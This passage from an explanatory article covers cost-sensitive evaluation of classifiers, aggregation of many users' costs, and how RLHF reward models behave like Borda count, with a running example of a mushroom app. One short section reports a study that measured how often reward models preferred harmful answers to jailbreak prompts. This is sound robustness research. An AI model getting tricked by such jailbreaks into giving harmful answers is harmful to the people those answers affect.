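| Cross-entropy | 0.2068 | 0.2071 |
| Boosting loss | 0.44 | 0.38 |

(B's error rate is now 10% because the photographer, seeing that B's warnings are right only 35% of the time, ignores them and files everything as edible.)

Model A does clearly better than the other model on the Brier score, clearly worse on boosting loss, and about the same on cross-entropy. A developer choosing between them would therefore favor particular users just by picking a loss, perhaps without knowing it.

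### When every agent agrees

Sometimes one classifier is at least as good as another for everyone. The simplest case is when its hit rate is at least as high and its false-alarm rate is no higher, since no agent with sensible costs wants more misses or more false alarms. A and B don't meet this condition, because B has a higher hit rate than A (0.95 versus 0.6) but also a higher false-alarm rate (0.2 versus 0.02).

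Plotting a probability model's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off gives its *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic). An agent can also reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve by choosing at random between two cut-offs. The agent's best option always lies on the upper boundary of all these points. If one model's boundary is nowhere below another's, every agent can do at least as well with the first model, at any base rate. If the boundaries cross, as they do for A and B, some agents will prefer one model and some the other. At a false-alarm rate of 0.02, A's hit rate is 0.6 and B's is about 0.1, while at 0.2, A's is about 0.67 and B's is 0.95.

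For calibrated forecasts, this kind of dominance is equivalent to doing better on every proper loss, a result that *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) draws from earlier theorems. A developer who finds that one curve lies above the other therefore does not need to decide which population to assume.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell found another way to describe dominance that covers any number of classes and any set of actions. One source of information is at least as good as another for every agent, whatever its costs and prior beliefs, exactly when someone could produce the second source's outputs by adding random noise to the first's, without knowing the true class.

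Suppose someone takes classifier A and randomly changes one in ten of its "edible" labels to "poisonous". The new classifier, C, has a hit rate of 0.64, which is higher than A's, and a false-alarm rate of 0.118. No agent that is free to ignore the labels has any reason to switch from A to C, even though C looks more cautious. C costs less than A only for cost ratios above about 22, and every agent with such a ratio would have an even lower cost if it treated all mushrooms as poisonous. Neither A nor B is a noisy copy of the other, which is why some agents prefer A and others prefer B.

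Both tests assume that the cost of an error to an agent depends only on the class. A bank that loses the amount of each fraudulent payment it fails to catch can be worse off using the detector with the higher ROC curve, if that detector misses the largest frauds.

Agents with different costs also agree if they must act on a fixed number of cases. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, work this out for a limited resource such as intensive-care beds. Suppose a hospital has K beds and P patients who need one, and its classifier finds T of those patients. It then makes K − T false alarms and P − T misses, which cost

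c(K − T) + (1 − c)(P − T) = cK + (1 − c)P − T

Only T depends on the classifier, so every hospital with K beds should prefer the classifier with the larger T, whatever its cost ratio.

### Whose costs are in the AUC?

When ROC curves cross, researchers often compare the area under each curve, called the *AUC*. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Using the AUC seems not to require choosing a threshold.

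In 2009, the statistician David Hand objected that the AUC averages over thresholds in a way that nobody would choose. Flores and colleagues explain that, for a calibrated model, the AUC is 1 minus a multiple of the model's average regret, which is the cost of its decisions compared with perfect ones. The thresholds in that average have the same distribution as the model's own scores. Hand complained that the scores therefore determine how much a miss matters, although the model learned only to predict outcomes. Because two models can have different score distributions, the AUC can also evaluate them for different sets of users.

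Classifier B has a higher AUC than classifier A (0.875 against 0.79), but the two AUCs are averages that weight agents differently. A gives 922 of the 1,000 mushrooms a probability of 4.3%, so 92% of the weight in its average goes to agents with a threshold of 4.3%, or a cost ratio of 22. Nearly three-quarters of the weight in B's average goes to agents with a threshold of 0.7%, or a cost ratio of 144.

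Hand proposed the *H-measure*, which uses the same distribution of thresholds for all models. When nothing is known about the costs, he suggested weighting each threshold c in proportion to c(1 − c), which is highest at 0.5. Using one distribution makes comparisons between models consistent, but the distribution is still an assumption about users. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 gets about 25 times the weight of one with a threshold of 0.01, so the default is a poor choice for detecting poisonous mushrooms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that Hand had in effect rediscovered proper losses.

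José Hernández-Orallo, Peter Flach and Cèsar Ferri replied in *A unified view of performance metrics* (2012) that the AUC can be consistent if agents choose their cut-offs differently. Hand's result assumes each agent uses the best cut-off for its costs. An agent with threshold c could instead label a fixed share of cases, 1 − c, as positive, starting with the highest scores. If all agents do this and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average cost falls in a straight line as the AUC rises, and the population of agents is the same for every model.

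This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the agents in it behave oddly. The photographer would have to label 500 of the 1,000 mushrooms poisonous when only 100 are, which guarantees at least 400 false alarms. An agent might reasonably do this if it trusted a model's ranking but not its probabilities. Flores and colleagues recommend the AUC for a similar situation, in which an agent can act on only a limited number of cases and the limit varies. For a forager who can throw away as many mushrooms as he likes, Hand's objection still seems right.

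### Net benefit and the range of plausible costs

Medical researchers often want to know whether a model is useful at the thresholds that doctors and patients might actually choose. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced *decision curve analysis* for this in 2006. It calculates a model's *net benefit* at a threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / all cases) − (false positives / all cases) × t / (1 − t)

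The fraction t / (1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss, so the formula converts false alarms into an equivalent number of missed cases. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel one true positive. Classifier A's net benefit is 0.060 − 0.018/9, or 0.058, and B's is 0.095 − 0.180/9, or 0.075. B is as useful as a classifier that finds 75 of the poisonous mushrooms and never raises a false alarm. At a threshold of 50%, A scores 0.042 and B scores −0.085, so treating everything as edible, which scores 0, would be better than following B. A plot of net benefit against threshold is called a *decision curve*. The curves for A and B cross at a threshold of about 18%, where a miss costs 4.6 times as much as a false alarm.

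Melissa Assel, Daniel Sjoberg and Vickers used net benefit to criticise the Brier score in 2017, arguing that the score averages over many thresholds that no clinician would consider plausible. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation, in which 20% of patients have a disease. A highly sensitive test has a Brier score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.20 for assuming that everyone is healthy. But for a doctor with a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test has the highest net benefit of all, at 0.17, compared with 0 for assuming that everyone is healthy.

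Part of this gap comes from how the comparison treats labels. The sensitive test gives only a yes or no, which the Brier score treats as a forecast of 100% or 0%, so the score equals the error rate. The published figures fit a test with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. If each label were replaced by the actual frequency of disease among the people who received it, 32% for yes and 2% for no, the test's Brier score would be about 0.14, better than assuming that everyone is healthy. But a highly specific test that finds only half of the people with the disease would still score better, at about 0.12, although its net benefit at a 5% threshold is only 0.10. The criticism therefore holds even when the forecasts are calibrated.

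Flores and colleagues keep the Brier score but limit it to a range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. They raise any forecast below 5% to 5%, lower any above 20% to 20%, and compute the Brier score. They then do the same with the true outcomes, which are 0 or 1, in place of the forecasts, and subtract the second score from the first. A sick patient with a forecast of 0.5% contributes (1 − 0.05)² − (1 − 0.20)², or 0.26, and so does one with a forecast of 4%, because every doctor whose threshold is in the range would send both patients home. Dividing the result by the width of the range gives the average loss over its thresholds. The limited score is still proper, but it doesn't reward a model for getting probabilities right outside the range.

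In the reproduced simulation, the sensitive test ranks first on the limited score and assuming everyone is healthy ranks last. The order is almost the same as for net benefit at 5%. Only assuming everyone is sick ranks differently, because it does well at 5% but is worthless at 20%, and the limited score takes both into account.

Their main example uses data on breast cancer risk. The drug tamoxifen can prevent some cancers but has side effects, and experts disagree about whether to offer it at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared four models, one trained with the 2% threshold in mind. Over all thresholds, that model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. Moderately changing the range didn't alter the result. This is a single dataset, but few users of such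 a model would care how well it separates a 60% risk from an 80% one.

*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) narrows the population differently, using a lopsided curve that puts most of the weight near the thresholds that matter in the clinic. Flores and colleagues object that experts can often name the lowest and highest sensible thresholds but can't say how quickly the weights should fall off around a peak. Weighting every threshold in a range equally has a different drawback, because an agent just outside the range gets no weight.

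One could also average net benefit over the range of thresholds. The result is close to the limited Brier score but not identical, because net benefit equals the base rate minus regret/(1 − c). Net benefit holds the value of finding a sick patient fixed as the threshold changes. Flores and colleagues prefer to fix the harm of a missed case and let the burden of treatment vary, because patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about side effects. Between thresholds of 5% and 20%, 1 − c falls only from 0.95 to 0.80, so the choice between the two averages rarely matters, but it matters more when the range includes high thresholds.

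The same researchers surveyed how the field evaluates yes/no classifiers. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, an AI model, to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability), and CHIL (health).

| Share of relevant papers reporting | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUC | not given | not given | 78.8% |

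Fewer than 15% of papers used proper losses as evaluation measures, and fewer than 5% did at ICML. A stronger AI model confirmed the pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Accuracy was so much more common than proper losses that labelling errors probably don't explain the difference. This means that many researchers train models with cross-entropy and then choose between them by accuracy. In doing so, they switch from assuming a population with many extreme thresholds to assuming that everyone's threshold is 0.5.

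### Is log loss neutral?

Some people accept all this for decisions but still argue, for several reasons, that log loss is the natural measure of how good a forecaster's beliefs are, however those beliefs are used.

The log loss for a week's weather is the sum of the daily losses, because the probability of the whole week's weather is the product of each day's probability given the days before it. The total is the same however one divides up the week. With three or more possible outcomes, log loss is also the only proper loss, apart from changes of scale, that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. (With two outcomes, this is true of every loss, because one probability fixes the other.) The decision theorist Robert L. Winkler argued that a payoff can be used either to keep a forecaster honest or to evaluate the forecaster, and that only a logarithmic payoff suits both uses.

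A gambler who reinvests all winnings and wants the fastest long-run growth should, like the merchant, maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Worse forecasts slow that growth by exactly the difference in log loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) tested this connection with the threshold agents in a simulated betting game. The agents' extra costs, weighted by 1/[c(1 − c)], matched the gambler's loss to four decimal places.

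But the gambler has a particular goal, so this argument shows which agents log loss suits. Agents with other goals would weigh the same mistakes differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes the view that log loss implies a "value judgment" because it gives great weight to small differences between small probabilities and makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something that then happens. If a model gives a poisonous mushroom a probability of 0 of being poisonous, its log loss is infinite, while its Brier score is 1. The forager would eat the mushroom whether the model reported 0 or one in a million. The extra penalty for reporting 0 instead of one in a million comes entirely from agents with cost ratios above about a million.

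Weighting all agents evenly still requires choosing a scale for their decision thresholds. The Brier score spreads the weight evenly over probabilities, and log loss spreads it evenly over log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). One argument for log-odds is that a change in the base rate shifts every case by the same amount on that scale. A hospital whose patients all have thresholds between 5% and 20% has no reason to prefer either loss, because both also give weight to thresholds outside that range.

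Log loss also has a disadvantage when some wrong answers are worse than others, because it depends only on the probability given to the true outcome. Suppose two models classify a death cap, and both give that species a 30% probability. One gives the other 70% to the destroying angel, which is also deadly, and the other gives it to the edible field mushroom. Both have a log loss of 1.20, although the first model gives a 100% probability that the mushroom is deadly and the second gives only 30%. The usual multiclass Brier score is also the same for both models, so the example supports putting costs into the loss rather than switching to the Brier score.

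The case for log loss as a neutral measure is strongest when other measures would rank the models the same way. Philosophers who treat accuracy as valuable in itself usually require a measure to be strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. Log loss, the Brier score and boosting loss all meet that requirement, so they all rank a model that reports the true probabilities best. They also agree when one calibrated model's ROC curve dominates another's. The curves of classifiers A and B cross, so deciding which has the better beliefs requires a judgment about how much each kind of mistake matters, in addition to the facts about the mushrooms.

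Log loss is still a sensible default when a model's future users are unknown. It gives low thresholds far more weight than the Brier score does, which is especially useful if some users may have a lot to lose from rare events. There is less reason to rely on a default when the users are known. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) recommend strictly proper losses for fitting models partly because researchers can tailor them "to the scientific problem at hand".

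## Combining several agents' costs into one objective

A developer who knows the users can ask them for their costs instead of relying on a default. But if everyone receives the same label, someone still has to merge those costs into a single cost matrix. The simplest way is to add them up.

### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a photographer and a forager both act on the labels of one app. A false positive costs them 1 + 1 = 2 units between them, and a false negative costs 1 + 1,000 = 1,001. The threshold with the lowest total cost is the usual formula with totals in it:

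shared threshold = total false-positive cost / (total false-positive cost + total false-negative cost)

This gives 2/1,003, or about 0.002. The photographer must tolerate many false alarms, but the forager is nearly as safe as he would be with his own app.

Suppose the app has 1,000 photographers for every forager. A false positive costs the group 1,001 units in total and a false negative costs 2,000, so the threshold rises to 1,001/3,001, or about 0.33. If a mushroom has a 30% chance of being poisonous, the app calls it edible, because that costs the group 600 units on average, while calling it poisonous costs about 701. Each photographer's expected cost falls from 0.7 to 0.3, which saves the photographers 400 units in total, but the forager's rises from 0.7 to 300. He could protect himself by ignoring the app, but only if he knew that "edible" could mean a 30% chance of poison.

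The shared threshold is an average of the agents' thresholds, weighted by the sum of each agent's two costs, so one forager again has about as much weight as 500 photographers. With ten photographers per forager, the threshold is about 0.01, and with 100 it is about 0.08. The mushroom with a 30% chance of being poisonous is labeled "edible" once there are 749 photographers per forager.

The ratio of photographers to foragers can change which classifier a developer picks. Of the two classifiers in the previous section, B, which misses fewer poisonous mushrooms, has the lower total cost for one photographer and one forager. But A, which raises fewer false alarms, has the lower total cost once there are 275 photographers per forager.

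### Whose unit?

Multiplying all of one agent's costs by the same positive number doesn't change that agent's own decisions, but it changes the combined total. In the example, a photographer's embarrassment counts as 1 unit, the same as the forager's lost meal. If the embarrassment is only half as bad as a lost meal, the totals are 501 and 1,500, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the app labels the 30% mushroom poisonous. The developer can't learn which scale is right by watching the photographers, because they would make the same choices on either.

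One could try to avoid the problem by putting every agent's costs on a standard scale. Researchers who study voting often assume that each person's utilities add up to 1 or run from 0 to 1, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If we scale costs so that each agent's worst error costs 1, the forager's costs become 0.001 and 1, and the photographer's stay at 1 and 1. With one of each agent, the threshold rises from 0.002 to 0.33. Dividing the forager's costs by 1,000 has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying the number of photographers by 1,000. Choosing this scale is still a judgment about people, because it treats liver failure as no worse than a mislabelled photograph.

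The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of adding up individuals' costs. In 1955 he assumed that each person's preferences between gambles follow the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. To set them, Harsanyi argued separately that a fair judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Suppose the judge has one chance in 1,001 of being the forager and is otherwise a photographer. If a mushroom has a 30% chance of being poisonous, the judge expects to lose 0.60 units if the app calls it edible and 0.70 if the app calls it poisonous, and so would choose "edible".

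Even this judge has to compare embarrassment with liver failure in a common unit. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. Other economists doubted that any observation could show whether the comparison was correct.

The main objection to summing applies even if the agents' costs can be compared perfectly. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that summing treats separate people as if they were one. A single person might reasonably accept a loss of 299 units to save 400, but here the forager takes the loss without compensation and the photographers get the savings, 0.4 units each.

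### Putting the worst-off agent first

One rule, now associated with Rawls, is to choose whatever is best for the person who does worst. For the 30% mushroom, the worst-off agent loses 300 units on average if the app labels it "edible" and 0.7 if it labels it "poisonous", so the app should choose "poisonous". A developer can also minimise the worst *regret*, which is an agent's expected cost minus what it would have been under the better label for that agent. Labelling the 30% mushroom "edible" gives the forager a regret of 299.3, and labelling it "poisonous" gives each photographer a regret of 0.4. A developer can instead cap catastrophic errors by forbidding the "edible" label above some probability of poison, such as 1%, and otherwise minimising the total cost.

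| Rule | Threshold with 1 photographer per forager | Threshold with 1,000 photographers per forager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest total cost | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| Lowest cost for the worst-off agent | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Lowest worst regret | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Lowest total cost with a 1% cap | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Only the uncapped total lets the app call the 30% mushroom edible.

The drawback of the worst-cost and worst-regret rules is that they ignore how many people are on each side. If a mushroom has a 1% chance of being poisonous, both rules require a warning. The warning lowers the forager's cost by about 9 units on average and raises the total cost to 1,000 photographers by 980, and both rules would still require it if there were a million photographers. Harsanyi replied to Rawls that nobody lives this way. Someone who always avoided the worst possible outcome would turn down an excellent job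 in another city because the plane might crash on the way there.

The two rules can differ when someone faces a loss that no label can prevent. Suppose another user will lose 500 units this week whichever label the app shows. The highest expected cost for the 30% mushroom is then 500 under either label, so the worst-cost rule does not favor the label that spares the forager his 300. The other user's regret is zero under both labels, so the worst-regret rule still selects "poisonous". But regret depends on the list of options, and adding an option can change which of the existing ones the rule selects, even if the new option would never be selected itself.

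With a cap, nobody has to decide how many embarrassed photographers are as bad as one poisoned forager. But the developer still has to choose the cap, and 1% is the threshold of an agent whose cost ratio is 99. A cap on the average rate is also weaker than a cap on each mushroom's risk, just as the hospital's average guarantee could hide dangerous operations. An app might see 970 mushrooms that are certainly safe and 30 that each have a 30% chance of being poisonous. It could label all 1,000 edible and still meet a 1% average cap, because only about nine would be poisonous.

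If the cap is too tight, the app becomes useless. Classifier B still qualifies if the app may miss at most 5% of the poisonous mushrooms, but neither A nor B qualifies at 1%, and the developer may have to label every mushroom poisonous.

### Votes in place of costs

Companies that train chatbots also have to combine many people's goals, usually without a cost matrix. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose the response they prefer from each pair. A *reward model* learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices, and further training steers the chatbot towards high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, doesn't use a separate reward model but has the same problem of combining people's goals, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

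The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the formula gives the probability that a person prefers a as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and people's actual choices. The formula assumes that everyone's choices come from the same scores plus some noise. When people want different things, the learned scores are a compromise between their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that rates each response by the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

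The proof uses the fact that, when the loss is at its minimum, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. If the two differed, moving that response's score up or down would reduce the loss. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the win rates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

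The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each response whatever score fits best. Real reward models have to score all responses with one set of parameters, which can make their rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a simple linear model can rank a response below one that everybody likes less.

### How a minority loses

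Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises US students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. In the version here, 80% of users are high-income, and the costs are invented.

| Response | Cost to each high-income student | Cost to each low-income student | Average cost | Borda count |
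| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention the grant | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant would have a much lower total cost, but the reward model gives a higher score to leaving it out. The scores would be the same even if each low-income student lost 10,000 units, because a choice between two responses records only which one a student prefers.

Borda count is also a sum, but of ranks instead of costs. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking. So moving up one place counts the same for everyone, however much it matters to them. This is another way of putting people on a standard scale, and the developer may not know that the training loss does this.

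They also show that when the disagreement is noise that affects every response in the same way, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when a few people care about some responses far more than everyone else does.

Borda count can also help a minority. Suppose there are three possible responses: leave the grant out, mention it briefly, or explain it at length. 60% of the students prefer them in that order, while 40% like the brief mention most and leaving the grant out least. Leaving the grant out beats each of the other responses by 60% to 40%, so its Borda count is 0.6. The brief mention wins 40% against leaving it out and 100% against the long explanation, so its Borda count is 0.7 and it comes first. This is a reasonable compromise for the 40%, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it among the rule's known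 failures, since Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head to head.

But the compromise wins only because the long explanation is also an option, even though it is nobody's first choice. If the long explanation were removed, leaving the grant out would win by 60% to 40%. Leaving the grant out would also win if the majority falsely claimed to prefer the long explanation to the brief mention, because the brief mention's count would fall to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators (the people who make the comparisons) have this incentive to lie whenever training follows Borda count.

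### Scoring the disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean and a variance, and the other, called categorical, learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. A wide range can mean that people are judging the response by different standards. A cautious developer can rank responses by a low point in the range, such as the score a response has only a 1% chance of falling below.

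The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models weren't given the criterion used for each pair. The researchers then used *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

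| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores helped prevent jailbreaks only when the researchers also ranked responses cautiously. They tested disagreement between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, and they tested only the scores, not a chatbot trained on them.

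Whether the method would help the low-income students is less clear. In the mean-and-variance version, an 80–20 split determines only the size of the gap between the two means relative to the combined spread. A cautious ranking would favour whichever response has the narrower range, and the split doesn't show which one that is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

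Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the data leave the spread uncertain, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. In their tests, the mean-and-variance model did about as well as the standard one. They then added rough labels for whether each response was good, normal or bad, which is enough in theory to determine both the mean and the spread. For a small model trained on a dataset called MultiPref, accuracy on one benchmark was 71.7% with the standard method, 73.2% with mean and variance, and 80.4% with labels from one AI judge. On a second benchmark the figures were 59.3%, 57.7% and 58.2%, so the labels didn't help everywhere. An AI judge's opinion of a response is also weak evidence of how much a low-income student loses by it.

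A mean and a variance may be the wrong way to describe a group of annotators. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that annotators in two datasets often fall into clusters or opposite camps instead of varying slightly around an average.

Asking people better questions might help more than improving the models. An even split between two responses could mean that people are in two firm camps, that everyone is answering almost at random, or that nobody has a preference but they all had to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Asking each person twice reveals the camps, because their members repeat their answers while random answers change half the time. Letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference. So far the researchers have tested this only on synthetic data, and people who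 answer consistently may still have only a weak preference.

### Other ways to count

*Differential Voting* (2026) proposes training losses that follow other voting rules, such as Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. This makes the choice of rule explicit, but it can't help the 20%. With only two responses, any rule that counts everyone's vote equally and picks one winner will choose the response that omits the grant, unless the rule sometimes lets the less popular response win.

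*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a chatbot so that people would not, on average, prefer any other chatbot's responses to its own. Gölz and colleagues studied how far this method and RLHF can fall short of the best possible average utility. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. When β is 10, a person has a 73% chance of choosing a response whose utility is 0.1 higher than the alternative's. With that β and only one comparison per person, Nash learning guarantees about a fifth of the best possible average utility, and no method can guarantee more. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large, and it can be far worse when training keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as it usually does.

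These are worst cases for the average, and a better average guarantee doesn't necessarily protect a minority. If one response beats every other head to head, Nash learning always chooses it. It would therefore leave the grant out in both examples, including the one where Borda count chose the brief mention.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size. If that aim were fully met, the college chatbot would mention the grant in one answer out of five, so a low-income student who asked once would still have an 80% chance of not hearing about it.

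Another option is to use several objectives instead of one. In robot simulations, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) divided users into two, three or five groups with similar preferences and learned a reward for each. The separate rewards tended to produce higher welfare than one pooled reward, even when the feedback was sparse and noisy. A reward model for low-income students would give higher scores to answers that mention the grant, but using it would require identifying those students.

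## Building costs into training

A developer can use a cost matrix in two ways. *Cost-weighted training* includes the costs in the loss that the model is trained to minimize. *After-training adjustment* trains the model without the costs, then applies them to its predicted probabilities. With unlimited data and a model that can match the true probabilities, both methods lead to the same decisions. In practice, developers have neither, and the evidence is mixed on which method then leads to lower costs for users.

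### Weights and copies

The most common form of cost-weighted training is *class weighting*, which multiplies the loss on every positive example by a number w and leaves the negative examples alone. If a mushroom has a probability q of being poisonous and the model's output is p, the expected cross-entropy becomes

−w × q × ln p − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

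So the weight multiplies the odds. If w is 99, the model outputs about 75% for a mushroom with a 3% chance of being poisonous. A developer who sets w to the cost ratio can keep the usual cut-off of 0.5, because the output passes 0.5 exactly when the true probability passes the decision threshold of 1/(1 + w).

*Resampling* changes the data instead of the loss, by copying positive examples or leaving out negative ones. Elkan proved a theorem about how many negative examples to use. If the classifier's cut-off is p₀ and the agent's threshold is p*, the developer should multiply the number of negative examples by

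[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

This works for the same reason as the clinic's correction for a new base rate. Keeping a share k of the negative examples multiplies the odds that any case is positive by 1/k, and the formula gives the k that turns the odds at p* into the odds at p₀. When p₀ is 0.5, k is 1 divided by the cost ratio.

A developer with 100 poisonous and 900 edible mushrooms and a cost ratio of 9 should therefore keep 100 of the edible ones. For the forager's cost ratio of 1,000, the formula gives 0.9, which is less than one mushroom, so the developer would have to copy each poisonous mushroom 1,000 times instead. Copying slows training and adds no information about what poisonous mushrooms look like.

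Elkan expected his theorem to make little difference in practice, arguing that changing the balance of training examples has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce.

### When the model is too simple

The strongest argument for cost-weighted training applies to models that can't represent the true probabilities. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) proved in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that if a model can represent them, adjusting for costs after training approaches the lowest possible cost for every cost ratio as the training data grow. If it can't, a different model may be best for each cost ratio.

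In an example from *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021), each case has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both between 0.1 and 1, and the probability that it is positive is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). An agent with a threshold of 0.5 should act when x₁ is greater than x₂, and one with a threshold of 0.25 should act when x₁ is greater than a third of x₂. On a graph of the two measurements, these boundaries are straight lines with different slopes.

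A linear model adds up the measurements with fixed multipliers, so all its boundaries are parallel. If the cases are spread evenly, training without weights gives a score that depends only on x₁ − x₂. A case with measurements 0.1 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.17, and one with 0.6 and 1 has a probability of 0.375, so the agent with a threshold of 0.25 should act only on the second. But x₁ − x₂ is −0.4 for both, so they get the same score and no cut-off can separate them. Recalibrating the model doesn't help, because it gives equal scores the same new probability. Cost-weighted training can help, since it can change the slope of the boundary.

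The developer could also change the model. The log-odds in this example are ln x₁ − ln x₂, so a linear model that received the logarithms of the measurements could match the true probabilities exactly. The costs would then affect only the cut-off.

Dmochowski and colleagues constructed a similar case from two overlapping clouds of points. The best straight boundaries for the most extreme cost ratios they plotted, 99 and 1/99, were at right angles, while training without weights gave the same slope for every ratio. Even so, cost-weighted training reduced costs less than this difference in slope suggests. With only ten training examples, no method could reliably find the better slope. With very many examples, adjusting for costs after training came close to the lowest cost, because the extra mistakes were mostly of the less costly kind.

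They also compared the methods on real data, using linear models. Including the costs in training did not help substantially on two small datasets, with 306 and 748 cases, but it clearly reduced the agent's cost on two larger ones, with 19,020 and 32,561 cases. The method that did best on the larger datasets minimised a smoothed version of the agent's actual cost. This smoothed cost can have many low points, so the researchers had to restart the search 100 times. They recommend weighted cross-entropy instead, which has a single low point for a linear model. Weighted cross-entropy is never lower than the smoothed cost, so reducing it also lowers the upper limit on that cost.

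Their last test used records of 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank, each with a different profit or loss. After-training adjustment earned an average of 3.0 Deutsche Marks per applicant, weighted cross-entropy 19.8 and the smoothed cost 21.2. The standard errors were between 12 and 18 marks, so the averages alone would not show that one method was better. A paired test found a significant difference (p < 0.01), but it was a sign test, which counts how often one method beats another and ignores by how much. This makes it weaker evidence about average profit than it looks.

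Large weights also make a dataset effectively smaller. A common formula for the effective number of examples is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 100 poisonous mushrooms each have a weight of 1,000 and 900 edible ones each have a weight of 1, the formula gives about 102 examples instead of 1,000. Dmochowski and colleagues warn that a model trained on a few heavily weighted examples is more likely to *overfit*, or learn accidental details of those examples that don't hold for new cases.

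Training on the final cost is also popular for planning problems, where a model's predictions are used to choose among a huge number of possible plans. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as effective but notes that they often have to solve the planning problem repeatedly during training. Someone using a classifier to choose between two actions has a much easier problem and can solve it with a single threshold.

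### A network with costs built in

Neural networks are far more flexible than linear models, but some researchers want to build costs into them too. Using the Williston crash as their example, Sensoy and colleagues argued in 2020 that the costs of wrong classifications can vary with the agent and the context. They added that an agent needs to know when a classifier is unsure, so it can avoid acting on a bad guess. They did not yet have any experiments.

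*Misclassification Risk and Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Classifiers* (Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues, 2021) tests a method that combines the two ideas. The network gives each class an amount of evidence, which works like a count of past sightings, and adds it to a starting count. In the earlier method *evidential deep learning*, the starting count is 1 for every class, so a network with no evidence gives every class the same probability. In the new method, the network can redistribute these starting counts. The method also adds the expected cost of a mistake to the loss, so the network learns to give higher starting counts to classes that have a low cost when chosen wrongly.

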